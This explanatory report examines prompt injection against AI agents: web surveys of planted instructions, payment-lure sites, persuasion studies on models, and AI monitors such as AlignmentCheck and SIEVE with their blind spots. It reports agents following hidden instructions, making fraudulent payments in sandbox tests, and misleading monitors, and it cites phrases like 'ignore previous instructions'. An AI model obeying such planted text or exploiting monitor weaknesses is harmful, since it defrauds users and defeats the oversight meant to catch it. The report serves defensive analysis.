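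For the rest, a SOC can review a random sample. Checking 5% of the 1,000 closures takes under two hours a day. A single wrongly closed alert would probably escape, but an intrusion usually produces several. If an attacker got 20 alerts closed, the chance that at least one would land in the sample is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

An attack counts as detected only if the analyst recognises it, so the analyst has to read the original record. Someone who reads only the agent's summary will see the traffic described as routine, as the attacker intended.

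Tenet advises requiring human approval for any command and blocking the agent's outgoing connections by default. Blocking connections would stop the attacks that download a program, but not the change to a company's web address, because the agent makes that change through Cloudflare's interface, which it has permission to use. A rule that holds any change to where the company's web traffic goes, regardless of who makes it or why, would catch the attack. Infosecurity Magazine is therefore too pessimistic in claiming that defenders can't flag the attack, since the agent uses access it already has.

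Injected text in a log can also help the defender. An ordinary visitor has no reason to put a note claiming to be from the SOC administrator in the user-agent field, so one is good evidence of an attack and should raise the alert's priority. In an office assistant, a false alarm might stop an employee's task, but it does less harm here because the log is already going to someone whose job is to look for suspicious text. Injected text is useful as evidence only when the injection is crude, because a planted remedy in an error report may look exactly like a real one.

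## Surveys of injected instructions on the public web

Anyone can download a public web page, so researchers can count injected instructions there, which outsiders can't do for private mailboxes or security logs. In 2026 an academic team and several companies published surveys of public pages. They found thousands of instructions addressed to AI systems. Most are meant to disrupt or turn away automated readers, and a few are meant to steal money or data.

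### How researchers search

Surveys usually search Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Google searched several snapshots and published its results in April 2026. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that ask crawlers to stay away, so it leaves out most social media. It also misses any instruction that a site shows to AI agents but hides from ordinary crawlers.

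The researchers then filter the pages by typical phrases. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, many of them variations on "ignore previous instructions". Running a trained classifier on a billion pages would cost too much, and one that flagged 1% of harmless pages would leave 12 million to check. The phrase search misses any attack that avoids those words, including the polite office notes that got past detectors in the adaptive tests.

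A phrase search also misses disguised text. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that put invisible characters between letters and split one command across several places. The page assembled other commands only after it had loaded in a browser.

Many pages that contain the phrases are tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's report, for example, quotes a dozen attacks and opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow them. Google used its Gemini model to separate such pages from real attempts by judging the intent of each passage and whether it fit the rest of the page. This step can miss an injection that blends in with the page's subject.

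Finally, people check the remaining matches. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 of their 27,860 matches, or 43%. Two reviewers labelled many of the matches in groups. The team accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends with a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Headers account for 45% of the confirmed cases. Checking by hand removes false alarms but can't recover anything the crawl or filter missed, so the researchers describe their count as a lower bound.

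### One page in 124,000

The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, which gives a share of

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0008\%,$$

or about one page in 124,000. They were on 285 hosts, or one in 87,000. None of the company reports gives both a count and the number of pages scanned, so no similar figure can be worked out from them.

The study's abstract gives a higher total of 11,700 pages, which includes pages from targeted searches of two other databases. Including them would change the share of pages only a little but would raise the number of hosts from 285 to 2,042.

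Website operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, and an operator can add the same line to thousands of pages at once. Injections in text from outsiders, such as job adverts, marketplace listings and comments, appear on 2,185 pages, or about one page in 550,000. Such text is the closest match on the public web to a message that a stranger sends through a company's contact form.

### What the instructions ask for

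Google sorted its findings into six categories: pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, promotion of a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, data theft, and destruction. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that one prank told the AI to tweet like a bird. One site tried to keep agents away by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and they were crude. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers had published in 2025.

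Khodayari and colleagues found a similar mix. Of the 15,387 injections from all their sources, 8,894 tried to disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 tried to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors. Only 13 tried to extract data. (An injection can have more than one aim.)

They also report that 99% of the injections are explicit commands to replace the model's task, and conclude that subtle persuasion is rare. But their search phrases are mostly such commands, so their search would seldom have found subtler texts.

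Unit 42 reports that in its parent company's monitoring data, 28.6% of cases were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content moderation. It does not give totals, but six, three and two cases out of 21 would produce almost the same percentages, so the figures could be based on very few sites.

Google's best-known figure is a 32% relative rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so nobody outside the company can tell how meaningful the rise is. It could easily be chance if cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if they rose from 2,500 to 3,300, unless a few large sites caused the increase. Google also doesn't state whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If the later snapshot was larger, that could explain part of the increase.

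### Sites that ask agents for money

The security company Forcepoint released a report, dated 22 April, in the same week as Google's. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that Forcepoint's monitoring had flagged. One contained a hidden comment with step-by-step instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another used the page's metadata to steer agents towards a donation link on Stripe, a payment service.

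Several of the ten look less serious than Sewani suggests. One combines a false claim that copyright law forbids an answer with a request for a poem about corn. Another is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case someone inspects the code, but the site's owner may have meant the instruction as a joke. A third is a request for a secret API key, but it also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag". In hacking competitions, the flag is the hidden answer, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

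*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July by Zscaler, another security company, describes the clearest case of fraud. The attacker built a website that looks like documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords so that it would rank high in search results. Hidden text tells agents that they can fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, by card or in cryptocurrency. A buyer who pays in cryptocurrency gets a fake key. The page shows the same offer to human developers, so the attacker could make money even if no agent paid.

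A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to treat the fake address as the official one and rank it first.

### Sophistication and shared tools

| Report | Most elaborate attack | Signs of shared tools | Evidence that an agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Promotional text for AI assistants | Marketing software apparently wrote it | None |
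| Khodayari and colleagues | Mostly fixed, reused texts | 54 templates cover 95% of cases | 1.6% of laboratory runs |
| Unit 42 | Scam advert with 24 injections | Labels for each technique on that page | None confirmed |
| Sewani | Fake system tags and a fake control code | Similar texts on several sites | None |
| Zscaler | Fake documentation with a payment page | Ten linked code repositories | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |

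Most of these attacks are cruder than those in the adaptive laboratory tests. The scam advert, for sunglasses marketed as military technology, was more elaborate. It repeated its message in many disguised forms so that an AI reviewer would approve the advert even if a filter removed most of the copies.

Sewani argues that similar wording on different sites suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues have far more data on reuse and state that it "does not show coordination". People who don't know each other can copy the same phrase from an article or a social media joke. Some of the reuse is within a single site, since one common template appeared on 1,463 pages of only two hosts.

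Zscaler traced the fake documentation to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a website built to target agents in a similar way. According to SC Media, some of these sites carried requests for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. This is good evidence that one attacker reused a method, but not that anyone sells it to other criminals.

Unit 42 had already described one of the ten sites, a shop for running shoes, in March. Unit 42's and Sewani's reports both include the PayPal page. Adding up the companies' cases would therefore count some sites twice, and agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it seems.

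None of the web surveys documents a kit for planting injections. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers' "industrial-scale" use of AI models for their own work, such as exploiting software flaws. The same models could make injections easier to write, but that doesn't establish that criminals buy and sell kits for planting them.

### Whether any agent obeyed

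Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given only the page's plain text. For commercial models such as GPT, it was 0.6% across all formats. The models had no tools, so these runs can't show whether an agent would have made a payment or sent an email.

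The format mattered because most of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that hides a sentence, so the model receives the sentence as ordinary content. A detector could compare the text a browser displays with the text the agent receives. It would raise some false alarms, since legitimate pages also hide menus and labels. It would also miss injections in plain view, which made up 38% of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data.

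Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it on the fake documentation with 26 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models made the payment. For the fake DeBank site, Zscaler asked the models which addresses they would trust. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when shown it alongside other websites but not the real DeBank, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown it alone. No model accepted it when the real site was included. As with the forged invoice, solving the problem took a reliable outside record, because the page's own text was not enough.

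Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but it tested its own agent and no real money was involved. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asks for, so they probably came from something else. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler reports no victims or losses.

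Unit 42's report has a similar problem. Unit 42 claims the first real-world bypass of an AI advert review in a heading, but writes below it that it knows of no confirmed success against a working system. Like the firms behind the Agentforce demonstrations, Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection against what they report, so words like "weaponized" deserve some distrust. Google also has AI products to promote, but its account is more restrained and close to the academic team's.

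### Why the web figure is not a base rate for email or sales agents

No real agent picks pages at random from the archive, so the share of one page in 124,000 doesn't measure how often agents encounter injections. An agent that mostly visits popular sites will probably encounter fewer, because Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains. An agent that searches for an obscure software library could encounter more, since the attacker in Zscaler's report tried to put a fake page at the top of the results for that search.

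For email and sales agents the figure is even less useful, because an attacker can write to them directly. If a sales agent reads 500 messages a day and one person sends it five injections, those make up 1% of the day's messages, over 1,200 times the web share. The next day there may be none. The base rate used earlier to estimate how many alarms are correct therefore depends on who wants something from the company, and a web crawl can't measure that.

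Surveys of private email would help, but the work published so far is mostly experimental. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an August 2026 test at Forcepoint in which hidden text took over an unprotected email summariser. The laboratory test used emails made for the purpose, so it does not measure how often such emails arrive. Google has promised a separate study of social media.

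A company can estimate its own rate by having people check a random sample of what its agents read. If they find no injections in $n$ messages, the true share is, with 95% confidence, below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no injections in a sample of 3,000 messages would therefore rule out a rate above one in 1,000 for the period sampled, provided the reviewers would recognise an injection. That limit is still over a hundred times the share found on the web, and it does not cover an attacker who starts writing to the agent the following week.

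## Comparison with the manipulation of people

Deceptive emails fool people as well as AI agents, so security teams already have decades of experience with them. Much of that experience should carry over to agents if prompt injection is social engineering for machines, as OpenAI and others describe it, but much of it won't if prompt injection is a flaw in how software handles text.

### A deceived worker or a confused program

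OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI. In its March 2026 article on agent design, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to that worker or make threats. Employers can't expect the worker to see through every lie, so they use software that caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls that a human worker would have in its place. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

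David C doesn't mention social engineering in his post for the National Cyber Security Centre. He attributes prompt injection to the missing boundary between data and instructions described earlier. One of his examples is a CV with hidden instructions for a recruitment system to approve the candidate. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix a language model's confusability.

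Both accounts lead to hard limits in ordinary software, though the limits may differ. On OpenAI's comparison, a payment agent could read a stranger's invoice and pay it up to a cap, as a clerk would. David C likes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes someone's text keeps only that person's privileges. A stranger can't make payments from the company's account, so an agent that has read the stranger's invoice couldn't either. This rule is much safer, but the company would need a separate component to make the payments.

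Some attacks don't fit the comparison with people. Collard (2026), in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, calls prompt injection phishing for AI, but gives the example of an invoice with a command in white text on a white background, which no human reader could fall for. A person fooled by a phishing email is wrong about who sent it but still knows it is an email, whereas a model can mistake part of an email for its operator's instructions. This is a good reason to agree with The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, which calls OpenAI's comparison misleading.

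The fake finance director described earlier would be as much of a problem for a human clerk as for an agent. For attacks like this, comparing the manipulation of agents with the manipulation of people is useful if techniques that persuade people also work on models.

### Human persuasion techniques tried on models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist on the team, had previously described these principles in people. In 28,000 conversations, the user asked for either an insult or instructions for making a restricted substance, both of which the model normally refuses. Each persuasive prompt had a matching control. For example, one request for an insult appealed to authority by claiming that a famous AI developer had said the model would help, while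 its control attributed the same claim to someone who knew nothing about AI. Across all the prompts, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

The team's follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason before they answer. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. In 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the compliance rates for each principle, and its 2025 columns cover only the insult.

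| Principle | 2025, control | 2025, persuasion | 2026, control | 2026, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

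The direction of the effect is well established, but its size is less certain. In the 2026 study, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that newer models appear harder to sway, which fits the drop in the effect from 39 points to 16. But the team also changed the requests and the scoring, so the newer models may not account for the whole difference.

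Compliance in the controls, which used no persuasion, also varied with how the prompt framed the request, from 2% to 90% for the insult and from 19% to 57% in the follow-up. Framing therefore mattered at least as much as most of the principles, and Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles.

They call the models' behaviour "parahuman" and suggest that models pick it up from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours, and from training that rewards agreeable answers. This is plausible, but they didn't make the same requests of people, so the studies can't show that models and people respond equally strongly. Commitment also has a simpler explanation, since the model had already answered an easier request of the same kind and language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text.

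In both studies the persuader was the user, whose requests a model is supposed to take seriously. The closest real case in the earlier sections is Project Vend, where customers persuaded a shopkeeping agent to give discounts. A well-trained model gives less weight to requests in an email or a web page, so the same techniques may have less effect there.

### False credentials and injections in a simulated market

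*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tested persuasion by a third party. In its simulated market, some agents buy meals or building work for customers, and others represent the businesses. A business could put manipulative text in its description, including invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and false credentials such as a restaurant award. Two other texts were prompt injections. The basic one was a fake system instruction to choose the business, and the strong one was a fake emergency warning against all the others.

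Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted ordinary persuasion, typically giving manipulative businesses an average of less than one payment out of a possible three. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were far more vulnerable. Injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business, and false credentials and invented popularity also increased the payments it received from the two open models.

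Models' resistance to persuasion mostly matched their resistance to injection, as it would if injection were only a kind of persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. It resisted false credentials and reviews but was somewhat vulnerable to the strong injection in the restaurant market. That injection combined a fake system message with alarming claims about competitors, so it is unclear which part worked. The experiment also used fixed, rather blunt texts in a synthetic market and did not test human shoppers.

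Every model also chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. This bias matters more for detection because a dishonest business could exploit it by replying quickly with a poor offer. It wouldn't have to write anything false, so a detector that reads the messages would find nothing wrong. The buyer could prevent this by requiring the agent to collect three offers before paying.

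### Ten phishing emails at a hospital

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation sent simulated phishing emails in eight separate months between January and October 2023, using ten different emails in all. Employees who clicked the link failed the test. Those in four randomly chosen groups then saw a training page, while those in a control group saw only an error message.

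Failure rates ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. On average, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, so the choice of email mattered far more than the training. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues also found no link between clicking and how recently someone had taken the annual security course. (KnowBe4, Collard's employer, supplied that course.)

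Attackers who keep trying do well against people too. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Weighted by the number of recipients, the average failure rate was 12.7% per email. If clicks were independent, an employee who received the average of about 7.5 emails would have a

$$1 - (1 - 0.127)^{7.5} \approx 64\%$$

chance of clicking at least once. The measured figure is somewhat lower, probably because some employees click much more readily than others. Repeated attacks on Claude models showed the same pattern, with some scenarios much easier to break than others.

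The trial is a reason not to apply the analogy too literally. A company that relied on telling its agents to be careful, because it tells its staff the same, would be copying a measure that barely works on people. Training a model is a different process because it changes the model's weights, and it can have a much larger effect.

### People and agents on the same deceptive pages

The best comparisons so far use web pages instead of emails. They test dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Few dark patterns contain anything like an injected instruction, so these comparisons test susceptibility to deception more generally.

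*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added dark patterns to 55 real consumer websites and gave the same shopping tasks to 29 people and five agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones.

| Test | People deceived | Agents deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, real sites with added patterns | 32.5% | 31.7% to 37.6% |
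| Cuvin and colleagues, generated sites | 31.0% | 59.6% to 78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, saved real sites | 33.4% | 55.0% to 71.4% |

Both studies found that people were deceived about a third of the time, but their results for agents differ sharply. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between agents and people. With about 300 tasks per agent, their study could easily miss a gap of five percentage points, but not one of forty. The results differ most for fake signs of popularity, which agents avoided more than 90% of the time in Guo and colleagues' tests but fell for 60% to 94% of the time on Cuvin and colleagues' generated sites.

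One possible reason is that Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's results on each generated task to make its dark pattern harder, although they did this only once per task. That would bias the generated tests against agents, but it doesn't explain the high rates on real sites. The two studies also used different types of pattern and mostly different agent software. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents that read a page's code as well as its image usually found the hidden button that closes a pop-up, while agents that saw only the image failed about a third of the time. A company therefore has to test its own agent rather than assume that it is as careful as a person or twice as easy to fool.

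### Why click rates and attack success rates don't compare

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares a click rate of 9% to 20% for people in ordinary phishing exercises with a failure rate above 97% for email agents. The researchers had optimised the operator instructions to make the agents fail. The comparison shows that a badly configured agent can be very unsafe, but it doesn't show that agents are five times as easy to fool as people.

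The two kinds of rate also count different events. Ho and colleagues counted a click as a failure, even if the employee then closed the page without typing a password. An attack on an agent usually counts as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, such as sending a file. Opening links may be part of a browser agent's normal job, so opening one should not count as a failure.

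The denominators also differ, because the hospital's rates include employees who never opened the email, whereas an agent that sorts a mailbox reads everything. Each employee received one attempt per month, but an attack success rate may cover the best of 64 attempts on the same task. The hospital also configured its filters to let the test emails through, so its rates leave out the effect of filtering, while some attack success rates include the effect of a detector.

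When reviewers of *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) asked for a human comparison, the researchers declined to take one from earlier studies because those studies used different designs, interfaces and scenarios. They noted that a proper test would need a broad sample of people and a cover story that didn't make them suspicious. An email test would also have to give people and agents the same messages, tasks, permissions and number of attempts, and score both by the final outcome. None of the email studies discussed here does this.

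### What a detector can use

An employee who receives a strange request may be more careful with the next one, although Ho and colleagues found that employees who ignored one phishing email often clicked on a later one. Most agents start each task with a fresh context, so a failed attack doesn't make them more careful unless the software around the model records it. The commitment results suggest that persistence within a single conversation can even help the attacker. A detector that scores each message separately would miss a series of harmless requests leading up to a harmful one. It could instead look for warnings in the model's reasoning, since Meincke and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote that the user was trying to flatter them. But the hijacked agents in the simulated bank rarely wrote such warnings.

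A person can also check a message through a second channel, for instance by phoning the finance director. An agent can do the same only if the operator gives it a way to reach people and requires it to check. The contact details have to come from the company's own records, because a phone number in a fraudulent email will reach the fraudster.

Software could have an advantage over people in checking a message against past contacts. An accounts clerk may remember that a supplier usually writes on Fridays and signs off with a first name. Software can search every earlier email in a second and report that the sender's address is new, or that the account number has changed for the first time in six years. It should take these facts from protected records rather than the agent's own notes, because an attacker may have inserted text into those notes during an earlier task.

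Employees differ from each other more than copies of an agent do. If a phishing email fools 10% of a company's 1,000 employees, the other 900 have a chance to notice it and warn their colleagues. If the company runs 1,000 copies of one agent, a text that fools one copy may fool most of them, leaving few to report it. The copies won't behave identically, because their users make different requests and the model's output is partly random, but their failures will be far more alike than people's. This similarity also helps the defender, because the security team can test a suspicious email on a single copy and, once it has confirmed an attack, block that text for every agent at once.

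The last difference is how often an attacker can try. The hospital's employees received eight emails in ten months, and anyone who received 64 versions of the same request in an afternoon would probably complain. An automated attacker can practice any number of times on its own copy of an open model without the target company seeing any of it. If the attacker experiments on the company's own agents instead, a detector can count similar requests across all of them, even though no agent retains a memory of earlier attempts.

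### Pressure without an instruction

Suppose an employee has asked a payment agent to pay this week's invoices, and one of them arrives with this email from the finance director:

> Thanks for sorting these out. I approved the Harrow invoice this morning. Harrow has moved to a new bank, so the account number is different from last time. They will stop deliveries on Friday if the money hasn't arrived.

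In the honest version, the finance director wrote the email and every word is true. In the manipulative version, a fraudster wrote the same words from a similar-looking address and owns the new account. Both emails use authority and urgency, but neither contains an instruction to the agent. The employee gave the instruction to pay.

A text classifier must give both emails the same score, because they are the same text. As with the forged invoice, there is no planted instruction to find, and paying is what the employee asked for. In general, if $x$ is the wording of an email, the odds that it is fraudulent are

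$$\frac{P(\text{fraud} \mid x)}{P(\text{honest} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{fraud})}{P(x \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

Wording affects only the first factor on the right, and a fraudster who copies the way finance directors write can bring it close to 1. If urgent wording were five times as common in fraudulent payment emails as in honest ones, and one payment email in 2,000 were fraudulent, an urgent payment email would have only about a 0.25% chance of being fraudulent. A few words can also be enough to apply pressure. In the 2025 persuasion study, changing who had supposedly recommended the model more than doubled compliance with a request for an insult. A detector that flagged every mention of an important person would flag much of a company's mail.

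A request not to phone, or to use only a new number, is better evidence of fraud than urgency is. An honest sender rarely has a reason to make such a request, because a check causes the sender very little trouble. But a careful fraudster will leave such requests out, as in the example.

Checking the sender's address would expose this particular fraud, but not one sent from the finance director's real email account after a break-in. The supplier database can't distinguish an honest request from a fraudulent one either, because real suppliers do change banks and the new account number won't match in either case. The company can instead hold every payment to a changed account until someone has called the supplier on the number already on file. This delays the honest payment briefly and stops the fraudulent one.

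Sometimes the company has no record to check. If a customer writes that a vase arrived broken, neither a human worker nor an agent can tell from the message whether it's true. Asking for a photograph helps a little. The company can also cap what the agent may refund without approval and count each customer's claims over the year. It will still refund some false claims, but it can notice a customer who repeatedly reports broken vases.

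## Whether AI agents can reliably monitor other agents

A company can phone a supplier to confirm a new account number because such changes are rare, but a programming agent may run hundreds of commands a day, too many for people to check each one. Some developers therefore leave these checks to a monitor. The monitor is usually a language model too, so the text that misled the agent may also mislead the monitor.

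### What a monitor reads

*SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, describes a case in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The agent fetches a document that contains the real account number, but an attacker has added a request to send a "service fee" to a second account. The agent proposes two transfers, which use the same permitted tool and take their details from the same document.

A monitor that reads everything the agent has read can check where both account numbers came from, and it may flag the fee as odd. But it also reads the attacker's explanation of why the fee is due, which has already misled the agent and could mislead the monitor too.

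If the monitor reads only the user's request and the proposed transfers, that explanation can't influence it. But the monitor can't tell which account belongs to the supplier, so it would miss a single payment to the wrong account, though it might flag two payments for one bill.

A monitor can also read the agent's written reasoning. If the agent writes that it is paying a fee because the document says so, the monitor can trace the idea to the document. But an agent that has accepted the attacker's claim may just describe the fee as part of the bill, repeating the claim without showing where it came from.

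Hiding tool outputs from the monitor also doesn't keep all of the attacker's text from reaching it, because the agent may copy some of that text into a payment reference or an email body, which the monitor has to read to judge the action.

### When the agent and the monitor make the same mistake

Suppose 5% of attacks mislead an agent, and its monitor misses 10% of those. Then 0.5% of attacks get through. Now suppose the text that misleads the agent tends to mislead the monitor as well, so that the monitor misses 60% of those attacks. Then 3% get through, six times as many. If $A$ means that an attack misleads the agent and $M$ means that the monitor misses it, the share that gets through is

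$$P(A \text{ and } M) = P(A) \times P(M \mid A).$$

An operator needs to know the monitor's miss rate on attacks that mislead the agent, which can be much higher than its miss rate on all attacks. Suppose 500 of 10,000 attacks mislead the agent, and the monitor misses 300 of those and 700 of the 9,500 that the agent resists. The monitor's developer can truthfully report a miss rate of 10%, even though the monitor misses 60% of the attacks that mislead the agent.

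The difference grows when an attacker keeps trying. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% if 0.5% of attacks get through, and 46% if 3% do.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses a simulation to show how valuable it would be for a monitor to be independent of the agent's model. The simulation varies how easily attacks mislead that model. Over the whole range, the attack success rate against a guardrail rises from 2.2% to 98.2%, while the two strongest designs with a separate monitor stay below 8%. However, these monitors enforce fixed policies, and their verdicts hardly depend on the agent's model, so the simulation can't show whether a monitor that is itself a language model would be as independent.

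It also shows that monitors of the same general type can differ greatly. Of 33 attack variants that worked, a simple list of permitted actions would have let 27 through, while the best monitor would have let one through. Two other monitors performed alike until the simulated attacker could try many variations. After 25 attempts, attacks succeeded 84.6% of the time against one monitor and 30.8% against the other.

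### AlignmentCheck and the agent's reasoning

AlignmentCheck is an experimental monitor in LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards from Meta. It runs after each step the agent proposes. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action, but not the tool outputs. The model decides whether that action pursues a goal other than the user's, and is instructed to let doubtful cases pass.

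In one recorded run, a user asks an agent to put costumes and other items in a shopping cart. A search result contains a planted sentence, written as if the user wanted to start over and see a list of saved apartments. The agent writes that the user has changed the request, then calls the apartment tool. The guard model receives the agent's false statement but not the search result that shows it to be false.

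All six guard models tested on this step flagged the planted apartment request, since apartments have nothing to do with costumes. The smallest model was right by luck, because its explanation described a product search instead. A planted request to buy one more costume would have been a harder test.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs recorded from ten models. The table gives the results for AlignmentCheck and for Prompt Guard 2, Meta's text classifier.

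| Safeguard | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

These figures allow a rough check for shared mistakes. AlignmentCheck missed 16% of the attacks that had worked on an agent, but 23% of those that Prompt Guard 2 had missed. If the two had failed independently, about 1.2% of attacks would have got past both, instead of 1.75%. The overlap is modest, perhaps because Prompt Guard 2 scanned text from users and tools, while AlignmentCheck read text from the agent.

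The 2.9% probably overstates how much harm AlignmentCheck would prevent. Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if AlignmentCheck raised an alarm at any point in the recorded run, even after the attack had succeeded. All the attacks also used the same template, and nobody revised them to get past the monitor.

AlignmentCheck's accuracy also depends on the guard model. On Meta's own benchmark of 300 malicious and 300 harmless scenarios, Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of attacks and flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. Much smaller models raised far more false alarms, so a company can't simply switch to one to save money. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can target the guard model along with the agent, and one of their precautions is to withhold tool outputs from the guard model.

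### SIEVE and tasks that the user delegates

SIEVE uses a language model as monitor only when ordinary code can't decide whether an action is acceptable. Before the agent starts, a model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write a plan of expected tool calls, including where each detail should come from. If the user asks for a $50 transfer to an account in a particular record, the code can check that the amount is 50 and that the account number comes from the right field. An action that matches the plan goes ahead.

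If an action doesn't match, or depends on free text such as an email, SIEVE passes it to the monitor. This model reads the user's request and the agent's history, including what the tools returned. It estimates how necessary the action is for the user's task, $N$. SIEVE combines this with the similarity between the request and the agent's justification, $T$, the reliability of the source, $Q$, and a preset risk for the tool, $R$:

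$$S = 0.7N + 0.1T + 0.1Q + 0.1(1-R).$$

All four values lie between 0 and 1. SIEVE approves the action if $S$ is at least 0.8, blocks it if $S$ is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user.

These weights make the monitor's estimate decisive. If the monitor wrongly concludes that an action is fully necessary, $S$ is at least 0.7, so SIEVE cannot block the action by itself. A money transfer has the maximum risk of 1, but SIEVE still approves one automatically if $N$ is above about 0.86 and the source and justification look perfect.

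Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark where the agent has to work out the right action from what it reads. SIEVE cut the share of 320 attacks that succeeded from 33.1% without a defence to 5.94% (19 attacks), and the agent still completed 97.5% of its harmless tasks. Calling the monitor only when needed cut the average number of monitor calls per harmless task from 3.60 to 2.05 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

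They then gave another model SIEVE's scoring policy, its decision threshold and the record of how it had judged the original attack. This model rewrote each attack, and the success rate rose to 7.5%, or 24 attacks, only five more than before. But the attacker had one rewrite per attack, whereas the browser attacks discussed earlier succeeded mainly because the attacker could revise them up to 64 times. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says it is still unknown whether monitors that check actions can withstand a strong attacker who optimises against them.

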